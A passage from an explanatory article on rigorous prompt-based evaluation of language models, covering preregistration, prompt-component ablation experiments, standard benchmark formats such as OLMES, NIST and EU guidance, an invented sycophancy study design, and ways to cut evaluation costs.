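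- the verbatim text of every prompt, including the prompt of any LLM judge
- the number of prompt versions and the models tried during development, and whether those results influenced the hypotheses
- the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rules for refusals and malformed replies
- every variant planned for a robustness check, with a commitment to report all of them
- a statement that data collection has not begun

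The question about prompt development is the most useful addition for LLM studies. A researcher who tried 15 wordings before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other attempts, since the researcher may have chosen the final wording because it produced the expected pattern.

Horton and colleagues (2023) doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes an undisclosed search easy, and that researchers register systematic reviews even though anyone can cheaply reanalyse the published literature. Critics can rerun a cheap experiment with their own wordings, which tests the claim more directly than registration does, but Vaccaro expects few reviewers to do so. Publishing the code would not reveal an undisclosed search, because the code contains only the version that the researchers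 kept.

To show how much selective reporting could change a result, Vaccaro measured anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question, type of anchor and treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1, compared with a usual range of 0.3 to 0.6 for people. A researcher could therefore choose combinations that support almost any conclusion. But the combinations include nine models and five questions, so some of the spread may reflect real differences in anchoring rather than an artifact.

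The demonstration also does not test whether preregistration would have helped. The evidence that preregistration helps comes from psychology, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between researchers who preregister and those who do not.

### Testing the parts of a prompt like a treatment

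Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, add a design taken from clinical trials. Their protocol divides a prompt into components and compares the full prompt with versions that each lack one component. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eye charts showing the letter E turned in four directions. The full prompt contained a rule for working out each E's direction and a block that restricted free-form reasoning before the answer.

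| Prompt | Rule | Block on reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Yes | Yes | 98.6% |
| Matched control | No | Yes | 50.1% |
| Minimal prompt | No | No | 74.8% |
| Rule only | Yes | No | Within 2.3 points of the full prompt on every chart |
| Neither component, same framing | No | No | 47 to 90 points below "rule only" on three charts |

The full prompt scored 48.5 points higher than the matched control, but the control scored 24.7 points lower than the minimal prompt. About half of the rule's apparent gain therefore arose because the remaining instructions did worse than a plain request. Someone who compared only the full prompt with the control would credit the rule with the entire gain. Blocking reasoning, which the researchers had assumed would improve safety, made no measurable difference when the rule was present.

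Before the main runs, Hu and colleagues deposited the prompts, hypotheses and decision rules. They also recorded a hash of each prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. They fixed the random order of the calls in advance and scored the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

The commitment mattered in the second demonstration, which used 64 images made by rotating 16 sections of mammograms. Hu and colleagues had said they would count the rule as effective if it raised accuracy by at least 15 points and the 95% interval excluded zero. The gain was 14.1 points with an interval from −3.1 to 29.7, so they reported that the hypothesis had failed. A later analysis gave an interval from 3.5 to 24.6, which excluded zero, and a researcher with no registered plan could have published only that analysis.

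The later analysis is arguably better because it accounts for the use of the same images with both prompts. The planned analysis did not, which made it less precise. A preregistration can therefore commit researchers to a poor method. When that happens, it is sensible to report both results and say which was planned, as Hu and colleagues did.

The protocol tested only one text for each version of the prompt, so the results concern one wording of the rule. It also calculated the interval for the 48.5-point gain, 43.2 to 53.7, with a statistical model that allows the charts to differ in difficulty but not in how much the rule helps. The control prompt was nearly perfect on some charts and failed badly on others, so an interval for the gain on a new chart would be far wider.

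### One format for everyone

OLMES, the standard from the Allen Institute for AI, specifies the layout, five solved examples and the scoring method for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so individual evaluators don't have to choose them. It scores each model in two ways and counts the better result. The model either chooses a letter, or the program compares the probabilities of the full answers, which suits weaker models that cannot yet use the letters reliably.

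Unlike the other procedures, OLMES does not help with a new research question, which has no standard prompt. It also does not estimate how much the scores would change under another reasonable layout.

### What official guidance asks for

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31.

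According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's principles for designing an evaluation are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, its term for eliciting a model's best performance. Comparability is the principle closest to internal validity. The draft discusses prompt sensitivity and tells evaluators to document their settings. Its advice on statistics covers variation from the choice of items and from repeated responses, and it acknowledges that the analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". An evaluator who follows this advice will report a confidence interval that omits variation from prompts, along with a warning. The mixed models that NIST recommends in AI 800-3 could instead include a term for prompts.

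The Princeton University researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend that evaluators systematically reword their prompts and run each task several times. In their tests of 14 models, agents often handled technical faults well but failed on rewordings of the same request.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, offers the document as non-binding guidance for outside evaluators. It requires the same scoring for every model but leaves open whether the prompts should also be the same. When the goal is to find out what a model can do, evaluators may tune the prompt, because a prompt that works badly with a model is a poor test of its abilities. This is allowed provided that they record each change, the reason for it and its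 effect on the results.

They also have to tune on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. The document does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of how a model tends to behave, and such tests include much of the research on sycophancy and bias.

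The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The appendix also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, to avoid underestimating what models can do. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. But the AI Act requires those providers to evaluate their models whether or not they sign, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories therefore have a reason to show that their prompts did not create a result, but the Code does not specify how many wordings to test or how to analyse them.

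### A study from start to finish

An invented study shows how the steps fit together. A researcher wants to know whether a user's mistaken opinion lowers the accuracy of Model A more than that of Model B. The researcher uses 500 four-option multiple-choice questions. The user claims that a particular wrong option is correct in the opinion condition and expresses no view in the control condition.

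The researcher begins by writing down the target score:

target = (A's accuracy in control − A's accuracy with opinion) − (B's accuracy in control − B's accuracy with opinion)

The target is an average over questions of this kind and over the ways users might plausibly state an opinion. A researcher interested in the worst case would need a different target and probably more wordings.

The researcher then lists everything that must stay the same in all four combinations of model and condition: the questions, the system prompt, the temperature, the length limit and the scoring rule. For settings with no exact counterpart in the other model, such as the amount of reasoning, the researcher has to state a rule, for example to use each developer's default.

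The two conditions should differ only in the opinion. If the opinion prompt includes "I'm fairly sure it's GLUT1", the control could include "I haven't looked at GLUT1 yet", which mentions the same option and has a similar length. A control that omits GLUT1 would be a worse match, because repeating a wrong answer might make a model choose it even if nobody endorses it.

Three people and two language models each write several pairs of opinion and control sentences. Before anyone sees a score, two raters check that each pair leaves the question intact and that its control sentence is neutral. The researcher then draws the final wordings at random from the pairs that pass, because choosing them by hand would be another ad hoc decision.

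The order of the options also needs balancing. With eight wordings and four rotations of the options, each question can appear in each rotation under two wordings. Both models and both conditions use the same rotation for a given question and wording. The researcher picks the user's wrong option at random from the three wrong options, so that it is not always in the same position.

For the pilot, the researcher sets aside 100 questions and reads the replies to five of them closely, looking for refusals, misunderstood instructions and replies that stop too early. These faults justify changing the prompts in both conditions. The researcher uses the other 95 to estimate how much the target varies between questions and wordings. A script can print the standard deviations without the averages, so the researcher does not learn which way the result is going.

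This split differs from the Network's starting point, which would leave only 100 to 150 of the 500 questions for the final score. The Network's split suits an evaluator who has to search for a good prompt. No one is searching here, so more questions can go toward the final score. This reduces the standard error, which for a model with 80% accuracy is 4 points on 100 questions and 2 points on 400.

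Suppose the target's standard deviation in the pilot is 3 points between wordings, 40 between questions and 50 for everything else. With V wordings and the remaining 400 questions, the standard error is √(3²/V + 40²/400 + 50²/(400V)).

| Wordings | Calls | Standard error of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 4.4 points |
| 8 | 12,800 | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 25,600 | 2.2 points |

Eight wordings are a reasonable choice, since doubling the number would hardly help. The 95% interval will extend about 5 points either side, so the researcher should not expect to detect a 3-point difference. It's better to learn this before paying for 12,800 calls.

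The researcher now freezes the prompts, question list, option orders and code, records their hashes, and registers them together with the analysis plan and the pilot history. In the plan, the researcher specifies how to treat refusals and what result would count as evidence that A is more affected.

The program sends the calls in random order, so both models and both conditions run over the same period. If it ran all the control prompts on Monday and all the opinion prompts on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night would look like an effect of the opinion.

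A program extracts the answers, and two people who know neither the model nor the condition read the replies that the program cannot interpret. The blinding will not be perfect, since a reply such as "I see why you'd think so" reveals the condition. The researcher can remove such sentences or report how many replies needed a human reader.

The analysis uses a mixed-effects model that includes the LLM, the condition and their interaction, with questions and wordings as random factors. All three effects have to vary between wordings, because a model in which wording changes only the overall accuracy would leave out the 3 points from the pilot. The target is in points of accuracy, so the researcher converts the estimates back from log-odds before drawing the conclusion.

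Finally, the report gives the difference for each of the eight wordings as well as the average, and the archive contains the rejected wordings and all raw outputs. If the difference is between 4 and 9 points for seven wordings and −6 for the eighth, readers can look at the eighth and judge whether it is a bad prompt or a sign that the effect depends on phrasing.

### Which steps have support from tests

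| Step | Artifact it prevents | Evidence from LLM evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| State the target score first | A summary chosen because it favours one model | Recommended only |
| Match the two conditions | An effect of length, repetition or missing content that looks like an effect of the condition | Tested: extra control prompts changed the interpretation of Hu and colleagues' result, and restoring lost answer options recovered much of the drop in Gringras's study |
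| Have two people check the wordings | Variants that change the task | One demonstration without a comparison group |
| Balance order and labels | Position and label bias | Tested by Brucks and Toubia |
| Keep pilot items separate | A prompt that won by luck | Tested: the best prompt often changed between samples in the study by Du and colleagues |
| Set the number of wordings from a pilot | Too few wordings to support the conclusion | Tested by Messing on benchmark data |
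| Register and freeze the materials | Undisclosed searches and changes of plan | Recommended, with indirect evidence from psychology |
| Randomise the calls | A change in the service that looks like an effect | Recommended only |
| Score blind | Lenient readings of replies that fit the hypothesis | Recommended only |
| Treat wordings as a random factor | Intervals that are too narrow | Tested by Messing |
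| Report every prompt | Selective reporting | Recommended only |

An untested step can still be sound. Randomising the order of calls, for example, takes one line of code, and the argument for it is the same as in any other experiment. The existing tests cover individual steps, and none shows whether researchers who follow a complete protocol reach conclusions that hold up more often. An experiment could test this by giving many researchers the same hypotheses, randomly assigning half of them to follow a protocol, and repeating every study with new wordings.

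### Cutting the cost

For short questions, the model calls are often cheap. Hu and colleagues estimate that a minimal run of their protocol takes about 150 calls and costs about 15 dollars. People's time probably costs more, and on long agent tasks even a few extra prompts can be expensive.

Evaluators can make fewer model calls by testing only some combinations of features. Five features with two settings each, as in the study by Brucks and Toubia, make 32 prompts. Coding the settings as +1 and −1 and keeping only the prompts whose five codes multiply to +1 leaves 16. Each setting of a feature still appears in half of the prompts. The effect of each feature is mixed only with the interaction among the other four, which is usually small.

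Cutting the set to eight prompts is riskier because the effects of single features can then no longer be separated from interactions between two features. Such interactions can be large. For example, GPT-4's order bias was much stronger when the labels were symbols than when they were letters. An evaluator who can run only a few prompts and doesn't need to measure the biases should balance only order and labels, as Brucks and Toubia recommend.

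A different design suits prompts built from optional parts, such as a worked example or a request to check the answer. Including every part makes the prompt long, which can itself lower accuracy. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs in which every prompt contains the same number of parts. If n prompts each contain k of the p parts, a perfectly balanced design uses each part in nk/p prompts and each pair of parts in nk(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)) prompts.

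Seven prompts are enough to balance seven parts with three per prompt: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, where each digit stands for a part. Every part appears three times and every pair appears together once, whereas testing all possible sets of three would take 35 prompts. Perfect balance is impossible for many other combinations of numbers, so Xie and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a nearly balanced design. The algorithm compared well with existing methods in their simulations and in a case study with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

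Because every prompt contains three parts, this design shows which parts work better than others but not whether adding parts helps. It can also mislead if two parts work only together. In the eye-chart experiment, removing the block on reasoning from the control prompt lowered accuracy on one chart and raised it on another. This design is therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of parts before a fuller test of the promising ones.

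### Keeping room for discovery

Researchers often discover unexpected behaviour by trying things out, and a rule that every study must follow a plan could discourage this. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers can explore, but they should label exploratory work and confirm interesting findings in a separate registered study. They can also commit to a plan with branches, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and using harder questions if it is above 90%.

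A researcher can run the whole study, keep the prompt that worked and register it afterwards as if it were new. The question about development history does not prevent this, but the researcher would have to lie in answering it rather than just leave the earlier runs out, which is riskier. Thomas and colleagues propose testing the registered prompt on a model that did not exist at the time of registration, which gives stronger protection where the research question allows it.

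### Wordings that are too alike

As Messing warned, variants written by one language model may be too alike, which would make the measured variation between prompts too small. Suppose the standard deviation between real users' wordings in the example above is 6 points instead of 3. The standard error with eight wordings would then be 3.0 points instead of 2.4, and researchers could not detect the mistake from the data.

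Using several people and models as writers reduces the problem. Raters can check for diversity as well as equivalence, as the two researchers did for the rewritten TruthfulQA questions. A sample of users' actual messages, if available, is better still, because the target score concerns what users write. Even with a small sample, the researcher can compare the spread among users' wordings with the spread among generated ones to see whether the generated set is far too narrow.

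### Hosted models that change

Researchers can use a hash to verify that a prompt is unchanged, but not that a model running on a company's servers is unchanged. Dobariya and Kumar's results on politeness reversed within months, although the questions had stayed the same. The Network warns that two providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and that faults in the serving software can lower performance without visible signs.

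Evaluators can specify a dated version of the model instead of a general name, record the provider, and save every input and output. Hu and colleagues spread their calls over about two weeks so that a temporary fault would not affect the whole study. Evaluators can also repeat a small fixed set of questions at the beginning, middle and end of the run, and check whether the results change more than they ordinarily do between reruns.

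These records help detect a change in the hosted model but can't restore the old version. For claims that others must be able to check years later, the study should include at least one open model whose files the researchers can archive. Its results won't confirm what the hosted model did, but others can use them to test the materials and the analysis.

### Reproducible and still wrong

A standard format such as OLMES makes scores easier to reproduce. But if the format favours Model A, everyone who uses it will find that A leads, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation. A frozen prompt in a registered study has the same weakness. For example, rerunning the matched control for the eye charts would keep giving about 50% accuracy, although a plain request did much better.

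Lin makes a related point about psychological tests of LLMs. A questionnaire that gives consistent scores across equivalent prompts has what psychologists call parallel-forms reliability. This consistency does not show that an anxiety questionnaire, for example, measures anything like anxiety in the model, however many wordings researchers try.

The makers of a standard could at least check once a year whether its format favours particular models, by running a few alternative formats on a sample of models. If it does, a new version of the standard could drop that format.
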